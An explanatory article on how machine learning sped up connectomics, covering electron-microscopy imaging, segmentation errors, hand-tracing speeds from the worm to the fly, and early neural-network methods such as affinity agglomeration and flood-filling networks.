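# How much machine learning sped up connectomics, from the fly to the mouse

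## What a connectome is and how one is made

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Connectomics is the making of such maps, nearly always from microscope images of thin slices of preserved tissue. Biologists published the first connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 1986, after tracing its neurons by hand. A connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain followed in 2024, and a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells, in 2025. By then artificial neural networks did most of the tracing, and people corrected their mistakes. Faster microscopes, cheaper storage and far more people working on the projects may also have contributed to the speedup.

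Some of the interest in connectomes comes from a more distant goal, whole-brain emulation. An emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail, and so behaves as the brain does for the same underlying reasons. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in calling a model that matches only the brain's outputs a simulation. A connectome is one input to an emulation, alongside recordings of activity in living neurons.

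### Neurons, synapses and nanometres

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Thin branches called neurites grow out from its cell body. In mammals, most neurites are easy to classify as either dendrites, which collect input, or an axon, which carries output and is often long and heavily branched. An axon may form a synapse where it touches another neuron. At a synapse, a patch of the sending neuron's membrane called the active zone releases a chemical. A dense plate of proteins on the receiving neuron responds to the chemical, making that neuron either more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one).

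In fly neurons, by contrast, most neurites carry both inputs and outputs, and one sending site usually faces several receivers. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the fly connectome, therefore counts every sender–receiver pair as one synapse. It defines a connection from neuron A to neuron B as all the synapses from A to B, and most of its analyses leave out connections with fewer than five synapses because the automatic detector makes mistakes.

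Two neurites that lie side by side do not necessarily share a synapse. *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* explains that firmly identifying a synapse requires an image of the active zone facing its receiving plate. The tracer must also follow both neurites back to their cell bodies without losing them, which is a stricter requirement. The thinnest axons, and the necks of the small spines through which dendrites receive many of their inputs, are less than about 50 nanometres across. The imaging must therefore resolve details smaller than about 30 nanometres, according to *Estimating neuronal connectivity from axonal and dendritic density fields*. An ordinary light microscope with a typical lens blurs together anything closer than roughly 270 nanometres, according to *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation*.

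Connectomics therefore relies on electron microscopy (EM), which images with electrons instead of light. The main alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel and images it with a light microscope. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a version that enlarges mouse cortex about sixteenfold, enough to trace its finest axons and spines.

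Either way, the output is a volume of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) use a working limit for traceable tissue of cubic voxels less than 18 nanometres on a side, or voxels less than 13 nanometres wide and 46 nanometres deep. They warn that staining, contrast and lost slices also matter. Flies need finer images because their neurons' terminal branches are smaller. *An Integrated Micro- and Macroarchitectural Analysis of the Drosophila Brain* estimates that they require 8 nanometres per pixel or finer, and ideally 4.

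Halving the edge of a voxel multiplies the data by eight. Even at 18 nanometres and one byte per voxel, Collins and colleagues calculate that one mouse brain would produce 85.7 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). *Challenges of microtome-based serial block-face scanning electron microscopy in neuroscience* notes that a cubic millimetre of brain holds thousands of metres of neurite to trace. A tracer who made only one mistake per millimetre of neurite would therefore leave millions of mistakes in that volume.

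### From tissue to map

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is a good case to follow from start to finish because *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports what nearly every step required. It was mapped by MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a collaboration between Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton University.

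The first three steps are physical. Chemical fixing comes first, because dead tissue decays and soft tissue will not cut cleanly. *Selective Regional Loss of Cortical Synapses Lacking Presynaptic Mitochondria* describes a typical recipe. Researchers pump two aldehydes through the animal's blood vessels to hold the tissue's structure in place, then soak the tissue in compounds of osmium, uranium and lead, heavy metals that provide contrast under an electron beam. Alcohol and acetone then remove the water, and resin turns the sample into a hard block.

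Researchers then slice the block. The MICrONS team cut theirs into 27,972 slices, each nominally 40 nanometres thick, and collected them on tape. A machine did the cutting, but people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the knife if they risked losing several slices in a row, which would interrupt every neurite crossing the gap. Some laboratories avoid loose slices by putting the whole block inside the microscope, imaging its exposed face, shaving that face off and imaging the next one. This destroys the tissue, so nobody can image a layer again once it has been shaved off.

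Five automated electron microscopes imaged 26,652 slices in about six months, at about 4 nanometres per pixel, and produced 2 petabytes of raw data. The team chose a stretch of these slices 800 micrometres long in which no two neighbouring slices were missing.

The remaining work is done on computers, beginning with alignment, which combines the separate images into one continuous volume. For MICrONS, that meant aligning about 95 million image tiles. Software first stitched the tiles of each slice together and roughly stacked the slices. Convolutional networks, a kind of neural network suited to images, then estimated how far each pixel had shifted between one slice and the next. They could correct the distortion around a fold but could not restore the tissue hidden inside it. Large folds were the main cause of errors in later steps.

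Segmentation assigns every voxel to a particular cell. Neural networks trained on hand-labelled tissue first divide the images into many small fragments, which a second step, called agglomeration, joins into larger pieces of neuron. Synapse detection runs separately on the same images, locating each synapse and then identifying the two segmented cells on either side. In MICrONS it found 524 million synapses. People checked the detector by marking 8,611 synapses by eye in 70 small sample blocks. In that test, 96% of the detections were real, and the detector found 89% of the synapses present. If those rates hold everywhere, the map contains about 20 million false synapses and lacks about 60 million real ones.

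The next step is proofreading, which is mostly human labour. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes how a proofreader views the images and the segmentation together on a screen, rotates the coloured pieces in three dimensions, and joins or cuts them. By September 2024 the MICrONS volume had received 1,046,656 edits, more than 164,000 of them from an automated program. Even so, only 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons that the team had separated into individual cells had proofread axons. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, and each axon requires 100 to 1,000 edits, so one axon takes between a day and two and a half weeks of work.

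The last step, cell typing, uses expert judgement and computation to sort the neurons into kinds by their shape and connections. For example, the MICrONS team labelled cells by hand in one narrow column of tissue and trained models to extend the labels to the rest of the volume.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes everything after imaging, from alignment to proofreading, as historically the slowest and most expensive part of making a connectome.

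### Split errors and merge errors

Proofreaders correct two kinds of mistake. In a split error the segmentation breaks one neuron into two or more pieces. In a merge error it joins pieces of two or more neurons into one.

How much a split matters depends on where along the branch it happens. Suppose neuron A's axon forms ten synapses on ten different cells, and a damaged slice interrupts the axon just after the fourth. The segmentation then contains one piece with A's cell body and four synapses, and an orphan piece with six synapses and no cell body. The map is missing six of A's ten partners, and it doesn't show which neuron those six cells receive the input from. A break at the neck of a single spine on one of the receiving cells would have removed only one synapse from the map.

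Now suppose the axon is whole but touches the axon of a second neuron, B, where the membrane between them stained poorly, and the segmentation fuses the two. Say A receives input from five cells and sends output to ten, B receives from six and sends to eight, and the two share no partners. There are 50 two-step routes through A and 48 through B, for a total of 98. The fused object has 11 inputs and 18 outputs, which makes 198 routes, 100 of which do not exist.

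Both errors are common in real data. The first MICrONS segmentation contained 7,050 merged objects that together held 17,753 neurons. These merges were easy to detect because an object with two nuclei must be an error. A merge is harder to detect when it attaches a piece of axon cut off from its cell body by the edge of the volume, because it adds no second nucleus. As for splits, Bae and colleagues examined one thoroughly proofread cell with 1,412 output synapses and found that 359 of them landed on orphan fragments, so the receiving neuron was unknown for about a quarter of the synapses even though the sending neuron was complete.

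The published fly connectome has the same gap on a larger scale. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that 93.7% of the sending sites belong to proofread neurons but only 44.7% of the receiving sites do, because the receiving sites sit mostly on fine twigs that nobody has reattached. This does less harm than it might seem to, because fly neurons often connect through many synapses. A connection of twenty can lose half and still stand out clearly, though one of two or three may drop below the threshold. Even a published connectome is therefore incomplete, and comparisons of how quickly two teams finished depend on how complete each team's connectome was when it stopped.

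Merge errors are harder to repair than splits. Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026) point out in *ContactCut* that fixing a split can often mean just deciding whether two fragments belong together, whereas fixing a merge requires finding the surface along which to cut a solid object. For an earlier map of part of the fly brain, described in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a person checked each putative neuron for odd shapes and marked points that should belong to different cells. The software then immediately recut the object. On MICrONS, however, the most time-consuming job was extending axons, which means repairing splits. Each merge does more damage than a split, but a long, thin axon can be split in hundreds of places.

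### How many neurons there are to map

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (cubic millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 (whole nervous system) | – |
| Adult fruit fly | about 139,000 | 0.0175 (synapse-rich tissue only) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 |

The worm and fly figures are counts, and the exact number for the fly is 139,255. Researchers estimated the other two by dissolving brain tissue and counting a sample of the nuclei. The mouse figure comes from Swiss mice. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million for the C57BL/6 laboratory strain, using the same method.

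The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so small a sample, the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion, and that a second study, of five elderly women, implies 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual number. The dispute hardly matters for planning a connectome, because the highest of these numbers is only 1.6 times the lowest, while a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

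The step from fly to mouse is much larger in volume than in neuron count. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly but nearly 29,000 times the volume to image, which is more than fifty times as much tissue per neuron.

### Three measures of speed

"Faster" can mean three different things in connectomics, and they do not move together.

The most direct measure of what machine learning changes is human hours per neuron. The FlyWire Consortium, a network of laboratories and volunteers, spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading the fly brain. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is 66,000 hours, or about 28 minutes per neuron. This excludes time spent cutting the slices, running the microscopes and writing the software.

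The cost per neuron includes preparation, slicing, scanning, reconstruction and proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for inflation, it fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Cheaper microscopes or lower wages would reduce this cost even if the software never improved.

The calendar time needed to finish a map also depends on staffing. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 29 expert proofreaders spent an estimated 44 person-years over three years on a later connectome of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. With twice the staff, they might have finished in half the time, with the same number of hours per neuron.

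Calendar time also depends on the slowest step. E11 Bio (2024) roughly estimates that making a mouse connectome by EM would take five years of imaging, two of alignment and segmentation, and seven to fifteen of proofreading. The group, which is developing its own method to reduce proofreading, adapted these figures from a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. If those stages ran one after another, the project would take 14 to 22 years. Microscopes ten times as fast would save 4.5 years, while proofreading ten times as fast would save about 6 to 13.5.

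## Tracing by hand and the first automated microscopes, 1970s to 2018

Sydney Brenner, a biologist at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, chose to study the worm *C. elegans* in the 1960s because he wanted an animal small enough for electron microscopy to capture its whole nervous system. The worm is a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons, which are laid out almost identically in every individual.

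The first plan was to trace the neurons with a computer. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) dates the start to 1969, when Brenner hired John White, a physics graduate who had taught himself computing. The group's room-sized computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and a 22-megabyte disk, and arrived without an operating system, text editor or filing system. Once it had these, the operator projected the micrographs one at a time onto a digitizing tablet and traced the outline of each cell, and the software stacked the outlines into three-dimensional shapes. The system eventually worked, but never well enough to handle a whole worm, so the group went back to paper.

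### The worm on paper

Nichol Thomson, the group's microscopist, cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick. Eileen Southgate, a technician, made large prints of the micrographs, and she and White traced neurons through them. In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) put the total at about 8,000 prints.

The tracer numbered a neurite in pen, found the same neurite on the next print, copied the number, and repeated this until every outline in the stack had a number. When two numbered tracks met at a branch point, they belonged to the same neuron, so the tracer replaced one set of numbers with the other. If a neurite led to a cell body, the tracer gave it that cell's name.

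The group then followed every neurite through the stack again and listed its synapses. Since a synapse joins two neurites, it should appear on two lists, and the group re-examined any that appeared on only one. They also checked their tracing against the worm's anatomy. A neurite attached to two cell bodies, or to none, was probably a mistake, and so was a difference between the left and right sides of a largely symmetrical animal. Most errors came from lapses of attention on long, featureless bundles. The next most common cause was membranes cut at a slant, which look blurred. To the group's surprise, dirt and lost slices caused the fewest errors.

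The finished map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. It combined several worms, and one stretch of the body came from a male because the group had no hermaphrodite slices of that stretch. The map also had a major gap in the connections of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle that drives the body muscles, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*.

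Emmons counts 15 years from White's arrival to the completed map. That period includes the attempt to build a computer system, so it is a poor measure of how fast a person can trace.

### Clicking a line instead of painting a shape

By the 2010s tracers worked on screens, and most drew skeletons. To make a skeleton, the tracer clicks on the middle of a neurite in one slice, moves to the next slice and clicks again, and the program joins the points into a line. To capture the neurite's full volume, the tracer would have to outline it in each of hundreds of slices. A skeleton is enough for a wiring diagram because it shows where a neuron goes, where it branches and which synapses sit on it. It does not show how thick the neurite is or how much of its surface touches its neighbours.

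CATMAID, a program that runs in a web browser, became the standard tool for fly work. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* (Schneider-Mizell, Gerhard and colleagues, 2016) describes how it stores a neuron as a branching tree of points, rooted at the cell body where possible. The program records who placed each point, when, and whether anyone has reviewed it, and tracers can lower a point's confidence score if they are unsure of the path. A synapse is a separate point linked to one sending neuron and any number of receiving ones. All the tracers share one copy of the data, so a laboratory can immediately see what others have traced.

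CATMAID sends flat images, as online maps do, so a tracer following a neurite deeper into the tissue has to load one image after another. webKnossos, a rival tool from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, sends small cubes of data instead and fetches the next ones before the tracer reaches them. This allows a "flight mode", in which the tracer looks along the neurite from the inside and steers to keep it centred while the program places the points. In the older method, the tracer has to keep recentring three flat views set at right angles.

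### Repeat tracing and review

Tracers whose attention wanders miss branches more or less at random, so several people tracing the same neurite independently will seldom all miss the same one. Suppose each of three tracers has a 10% chance of missing a given branch. A majority vote loses the branch only if at least two of them miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. RESCOP, the program that laboratories commonly used to combine skeletons, works on the same principle but sets its voting rule from the pattern of agreement in a training sample. Voting helps little where the image is ambiguous and everyone makes the same mistake. It also multiplies the labour. The developers of webKnossos used six tracings for each axon and three for each dendrite.

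Schneider-Mizell and colleagues tested a faster method on the fly larva. One person traced a neuron, and then someone reviewed it from the tips of its branches back towards the cell body. Because nearly every neuron in the larva has a mirror-image partner on the other side, the team could also compare the two and look for the cause of any difference. Tracing and reviewing six neurons this way took 26.4 hours, compared with 107.7 hours for four independent tracings of the same six. Both methods found the same set of connections among them.

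The reviewed tracings missed or cut short 91 branches, but 89 were on the fine twigs where fly neurons receive most of their input. A strong connection is usually spread over several twigs, so missing one twig rarely removes the connection from the map. The team estimated that its method recovers more than 99% of connections with at least three synapses. Much of this depends on the fly's anatomy, though, since neurons in mouse cortex have no mirror-image twins to compare.

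### How fast people can trace

Published speeds for hand tracing in mouse retina, mouse cortex and the smell centre of the zebrafish brain ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 millimetres of neurite per hour. In 2017 the developers of webKnossos reported much higher speeds.

Fifty-one students with tracing experience were recruited to work on a block of mouse cortex measuring 93 by 60 by 93 micrometres. Half used the three flat views and half used flight mode. Everyone practised on 40 neurites, and the software emailed anyone whose chosen speed setting seemed to be slowing them down. Eight weeks later, 13 students from each group traced 20 axons they had not seen before. They averaged 0.96 millimetres per hour with the flat views and 1.51 in flight mode. Tracing dendrites, which are about three times as thick as axons, was faster still, at 2.11 millimetres per hour in flight mode. All these speeds include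 branches but not synapses.

Faster tracing was no less accurate. A single tracing in flight mode had 5.3 serious errors per millimetre of axon, compared with 7.5 in flat views, a difference that could be due to chance. An error was serious if it wrongly left out or added more than 10 micrometres. The faster students made no more mistakes than the slower ones.

The students traced axons 6 to 15 times as fast as the published speeds without using a neural network. Most of the gain came from quicker image loading, practice and encouragement to speed up, which made the students about four to ten times as fast as earlier tracers even with ordinary flat views. Flight mode added a further factor of about 1.6. The developers were testing their own product on well-aligned images that suit it, so other laboratories might gain less. They also thought flight mode had probably reached the limit of how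 fast a person can work with such images. If so, any large further gain would have to come from giving people less to trace.

Tracing in flies was far slower. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues spent 469 hours tracing 51.8 millimetres of neurite in the larva, including synapses, and another 240 hours reviewing it, for an overall speed of 0.073 millimetres per hour. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues measured similar speeds in FAFB, the image volume of the adult fly brain that FlyWire later used (*A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, 2018). They averaged 0.120 millimetres per hour, including synapses and proofreading, on neurons that carry smell signals into the brain, and 0.070 on 15 Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the fly's learning centre. A neuron of either kind took about 11 hours.

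Review explains only part of the difference in tracing speed between fly and mouse. Without it, the larva team would have traced 0.11 millimetres per hour, still less than a tenth of the flight-mode speed for axons. Marking synapses took some of the remaining time. Fly tissue is also harder to trace because the branches are so thin. A Kenyon cell's finest branches are about 40 nanometres across, no more than the thickness of one FAFB slice, so a branch running parallel to the slices may appear in only one or two of them.

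### The largest hand-traced maps

In 2013 a team led by Moritz Helmstaedter published a map of 950 neurons and their contacts in a piece of mouse retina. Students traced the neurons' skeletons, and machine-learning software filled in the volume around them. Zheng and colleagues cite a speed of 0.17 millimetres per hour for tracing in mammalian retina, not counting synapses.

The largest whole-brain connectome traced by hand is that of the newly hatched fly larva. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses through 4,841 slices, using CATMAID. They traced more than 99% of the neurons to completion but could link only 75% of the marked synaptic sites to a neuron. Most of the rest were on small dendrite fragments, which are laborious to reattach. When the team fully proofread ten neurons, 74% of those neurons'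 connections stayed the same, and most of the others gained a few synapses.

According to Dattaro, in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*, the map of the larval brain took five years, including more than a year of imaging. The total labour was greater, because earlier studies had already traced about half of the neurons. Many people sharing the work over several years could therefore trace ten times as many neurons by hand as the worm has.

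The adult fly has 46 times as many neurons as the larva, and nobody attempted to trace all of them by hand. Laboratories traced only the circuits they wanted to study. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* mentions 27 laboratories working together on FAFB in CATMAID. That study used about 1.35 million hand-placed points for some 1,200 cells of the visual system, though its tracers used automatic segmentations to find the cells.

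### Automating the microscope

For the worm, Thomson picked up ribbons of slices on small metal grids, and the group photographed them on film. Three later inventions reduced this handling.

In serial block-face EM, introduced in 2004, a knife inside the microscope shaves the block, instead of slices being collected. The images are well aligned because the block stays in place, which is one reason flight mode works on them. The webKnossos students traced a block imaged this way, but it held only about 0.0005 cubic millimetres of tissue.

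Focused ion beam milling replaces the knife with a beam of charged atoms, which can remove a layer a few nanometres thick. The voxels can therefore be as fine in depth as in width, which helps with fly neurites. The method is slow, however, and suits small areas. Tape collection, which MICrONS later used, keeps the slices, so a laboratory can image them later or twice, or share them among several microscopes.

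FAFB used loose slices on grids and gained its speed from extra cameras and a faster stage, the part that moves the sample. A scanning microscope builds an image point by point, but a transmission electron microscope sends its beam through a slice and forms the whole image at once, so adding cameras lets it record more tissue at the same time. Zheng and colleagues put four cameras under the beam, each seeing a patch about 8 micrometres wide, and built a new stage. In a conventional system, each picture took about one second to expose, and the stage then needed about four seconds to move to the next patch. The new system took four exposures of 35 milliseconds each and moved on within 50 milliseconds.

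Imaging ran at about 50 million pixels per second while a slice was under the beam, roughly 40 times the conventional speed. Changing samples and marking the area to image lowered the average to 27 million. The team cut 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and imaged 7,050 of them, producing about 21 million camera images and 106 terabytes of data.

Imaging took 16 months, according to *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy*. The whole job took longer. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain* dates the preparation of the brain to 2013 and the finished images to 2018. At one byte per pixel, a single microscope running continuously at 27 million pixels per second would have recorded 106 terabytes in about 45 days. The team had two four-camera microscopes and a slower robotic one,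 so the equipment must have been idle, under development or under repair for most of the 16 months. At the conventional speed, recording alone would have taken 2.7 years of continuous operation.

Imaging the larva's brain also took more than a year, though that brain is about a hundredth of the size of the adult's. Better microscopes therefore let researchers image about a hundred times as much brain in roughly the same calendar time, before machine learning played a large part in the work.

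### What it would take to trace a fly brain by hand

Once FAFB existed, tracing was the bottleneck. The length of neurite in the finished connectome gives an estimate of how long tracing would take. Dorkenwald and colleagues measured it at about 149 metres. (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, in *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers*, cite the same paper for a figure of 145 metres, which would lower the results below by 3%.) Dividing 149,000 millimetres by a tracing speed in millimetres per hour gives the hours needed, and dividing those by 2,000 working hours a year gives person-years.

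| What people traced | Speed (mm per hour) | Synapses and review included? | Person-years for 149 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells, FAFB | 0.070 | Yes | about 1,060 |
| Smell neurons, FAFB | 0.120 | Yes | about 620 |
| Mouse axons, flat views | 0.96 | No | about 78 |
| Mouse axons, flight mode | 1.51 | No | about 49 |
| Mouse dendrites, flight mode | 2.11 | No | about 35 |

The estimates from the slowest and fastest speeds differ by a factor of thirty. The lowest, 35 person-years, is surprising because it is almost exactly the time the FlyWire Consortium spent on proofreading. Taken at face value, it would mean that automatic segmentation had saved almost no labour.

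The mouse speeds are for one person tracing a neurite once and marking nothing on it, so the flight-mode figure of 49 person-years leaves out much of the work. Tracing each neurite six times, as webKnossos's developers did for axons, would raise it to about 296. Synapses would add at least as much again. In mouse cortex, marking an axon's synapses and tracing each receiving structure back to its dendrite took about 4.1 hours per millimetre, compared with 40 minutes for tracing the axon once. At 4.1 hours per millimetre, 149 metres would take about 305 person-years, bringing the total to roughly 600, close to the lower of the two FAFB figures. The agreement is partly luck, because synapses are much denser in the fly brain than in mouse cortex and fly neurites are harder to follow, and both differences would raise the total.

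The FAFB speeds are the better guide because they come from the right tissue and include the time for synapses and proofreading. But they come from two groups of neurons in one part of the brain, and the team traced many of the smell neurons only far enough to identify them. The calculation also doesn't allow for hiring and training hundreds of tracers.

The 149 metres also leaves out the twigs that nobody has reattached. This barely affects the comparison with FlyWire, because its proofreaders left out the same twigs. Hand tracing to about the same level of completeness would have taken roughly 600 to 1,100 person-years, or about 19 to 32 times the 33 person-years that proofreading took. Some of that difference arises because FlyWire detected synapses automatically, so its proofreaders didn't have to mark them.

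## Neural networks learn to trace neurons, 2009 to 2020

Tracing a fly brain by hand would have taken many hundreds of person-years. The alternative was to have software follow the neurites and people correct its mistakes. *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (Lee, Turner and colleagues, 2019) dates that ambition to the 1960s and 1970s, and puts the first use of a convolutional network to find neuron boundaries at about 2007. Such a network passes an image through layers of small filters. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a dark line, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The filters are learned during training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the network's output on example images matches answers that people have supplied, usually by colouring in every cell in a few small blocks of tissue.

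Over the next decade, researchers developed two main ways of using these networks. One finds the boundaries between all the cells at once, then assembles neurons from the pieces. The other traces one neuron at a time.

### Affinities, fragments and agglomeration

Many groups trained networks to predict affinities instead of taking the more obvious approach of marking every voxel that lies on a cell membrane. Srinivas Turaga and colleagues introduced affinities in 2009 and 2010. An affinity is 1 if two neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell and 0 if they don't, and the network estimates it as a number between 0 and 1. Each voxel has three affinities, one for each axis.

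Affinities suit sliced tissue, where a voxel may be 4 nanometres wide but 40 nanometres deep. A membrane can pass between two slices without filling a voxel in either, so there is no voxel to label as membrane. An affinity of 0 between the voxels above and below the membrane can still record the boundary.

A few wrong affinities in a badly stained patch of membrane are enough to fuse two cells, so a program can't reliably get complete neurons by joining all the high-affinity pairs. The second step therefore deliberately cuts the volume into fragments that are too small to be whole neurons. *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* (Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version, called a watershed. The program measures how far each voxel lies from the nearest suspected boundary and picks the points deepest inside the boundaries. It then grows a fragment outwards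 from each point, as water fills a valley, until the fragment meets its neighbours.

The third step, agglomeration, joins the fragments. For each pair of touching fragments, the program averages the affinities across the surface where they meet. It joins the pair with the highest average, recalculates the averages for the merged piece, and repeats until no average exceeds a chosen threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of noise, because one bad voxel pair among hundreds barely changes the average.

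Suppose five fragments of equal size lie in a row, each touching only its immediate neighbors. Fragments 1, 2 and 3 belong to neuron X, and fragments 4 and 5 to neuron Y. The mean affinity is 0.95 between 1 and 2, and 0.85 between 4 and 5. Between 2 and 3 it is 0.60, because the neurite narrows to a thin neck there. Between 3 and 4, which belong to different neurons, it is 0.70, because the membrane stained badly.

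| Threshold | Pieces after agglomeration | Split errors | Merge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1+2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1+2, 3, 4+5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1+2, 3+4+5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1+2+3+4+5 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 repairs one split without introducing a new error. Lowering it to 0.50 repairs the other split but fuses the two neurons. No threshold repairs both splits and keeps the neurons separate, because the false contact scores higher than the true one. Getting both right requires a better network, better images or correction by a person.

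### Measuring the errors

Counting errors is awkward in a volume with thousands of fragments, so researchers use summary scores. One of the most common is variation of information. Lee, Zung and colleagues (2017), in *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge*, define it as

VI(S, T) = H(S|T) + H(T|S)

where S is the automatic segmentation and T is the true one. H(S|T) is the uncertainty that remains about which segment a random voxel is in when its true cell is already known. It is zero if every cell is in one piece, so it measures splits. H(T|S) is the uncertainty about the true cell when the segment is known, and it measures merges. If p(s,t) is the fraction of all voxels that lie in both segment s and cell t, and p(t) is the fraction in cell t, then

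H(S|T) = −Σ p(s,t) log₂( p(s,t) / p(t) )

In the example above, with a threshold of 0.80, neuron Y is whole and adds nothing to the score. Neuron X holds three fifths of the voxels, two fifths in one piece and one fifth in another. H(S|T) is therefore −(2/5) log₂(2/3) − (1/5) log₂(1/3), or 0.55 bits, and H(T|S) is zero. At 0.65 the merge adds another 0.55 bits, for a total of 1.10. The scores at 0.90 and 0.50 are almost the same, 0.95 and 0.97, though the first threshold leaves two breaks and the second fuses everything into one object. The score depends on how many voxels are misplaced and doesn't measure how long the errors take to repair.

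In *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude*, Jain and Januszewski (2018) explain expected run length, a measure that their group at Google devised with the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology. It is the average distance one can trace from a random point in a random neuron before meeting a mistake. If a neurite 100 micrometres long is broken into pieces of 60 and 40, a random point has a 60% chance of landing in the longer piece, so the expected run length is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 micrometres. A piece wrongly merged with another neuron counts as zero, so if the longer piece had such a merge, the expected run length would fall to 16 micrometres.

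That makes the measure very sensitive to merges. Sheridan and colleagues object that attaching one stray twig to a large, otherwise perfect neuron lowers the score far more than fusing two small fragments, though both errors would probably take a proofreader the same effort to fix. They also point out that run length cannot exceed the length of the neurites in the test volume, so scores from volumes of different sizes are not comparable.

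### Better than people, on a small block

By 2017 the affinity method had beaten the human score on SNEMI3D, a public benchmark. Its test block measures about 6 by 6 by 3 micrometres, roughly a ten-millionth of a cubic millimetre. Lee and colleagues entered a version of the U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to capture wider context, then expands it to recover the detail.

They deliberately damaged the training images, shifting some slices sideways by up to 17 pixels and blanking or blurring others. They also trained the network to predict affinities between voxels as far as 27 apart. The later steps never used these long-range predictions, but learning to make them improved the short-range ones. On a larger block of the same tissue, the two changes together cut the variation of information from 0.94 to 0.53. Agglomeration by mean affinity, without either change, cut it from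 0.94 to 0.57. Combining agglomeration with both changes brought it to 0.51.

The benchmark used a different measure, the Rand error, which reflects how often a segmentation wrongly joins or separates pairs of voxels. The network scored 0.033 with agglomeration and 0.026 when the team instead averaged its output over 16 rotated and flipped copies of the images. The human score and the best earlier entry's score were both 0.060. The winning network had 1.5 million adjustable values, compared with 18 million in each of the three networks that made up the best earlier entry and about 34,000 in the network of 2007.

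The human score was only an estimate, based on the disagreement between two people. Lee and colleagues warned that an expert viewing the segments in three dimensions still readily found mistakes in their entry, and concluded that the benchmark was obsolete. The benchmark's images were also unusually clean. The 2019 review by Lee and colleagues shows, as an example, an automatic reconstruction of one large neuron from mouse visual cortex in which a proofreader could easily find four splits and six merges. Six of these ten errors were related to defects in the images.

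### Growing one neuron at a time

In *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016), Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Google and the Max Planck Institute replaced the boundary map, the watershed and the agglomeration with a single network that traces one object at a time.

The network has two inputs. The first is a small window of the image, 33 by 33 by 17 voxels, or about a third of a micrometre on each side. The second is a mask covering the same window, which holds the current estimate of how likely each voxel is to belong to the neuron. Tracing then goes as follows:

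1. The program picks a seed point as far as possible from anything that looks like a boundary. It sets the mask to 0.95 at the seed and 0.05 everywhere else.
2. The network processes the image and the mask together and produces an updated mask. The program saves this on a canvas that covers the whole volume.
3. The program checks six planes around the centre of the window, each four or eight voxels away, and finds the likeliest voxel on each. Any that scores at least 0.9 joins a queue of places to visit.
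4. The window moves to the next place in the queue. The network runs again, on the image there and on whatever the canvas already holds.
5. When the queue is empty, the neuron is finished, and the program moves on to a new seed.

The traced neuron can therefore grow far beyond the window. Because the windows overlap, the network processes most places several times and can correct an early mistake once it has more of the image. The program also makes merges less likely by preventing a voxel's probability from rising again once it has fallen below 0.5.

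The training of a flood-filling network also fits the task better. A network that predicts affinities trains on individual voxel pairs. Most errors on these pairs are harmless, but a few merge two neurons. A flood-filling network trains on whole objects within a small block, so if its mask leaks into a neighbouring cell, many voxels are wrong at once and the training corrects the network strongly.

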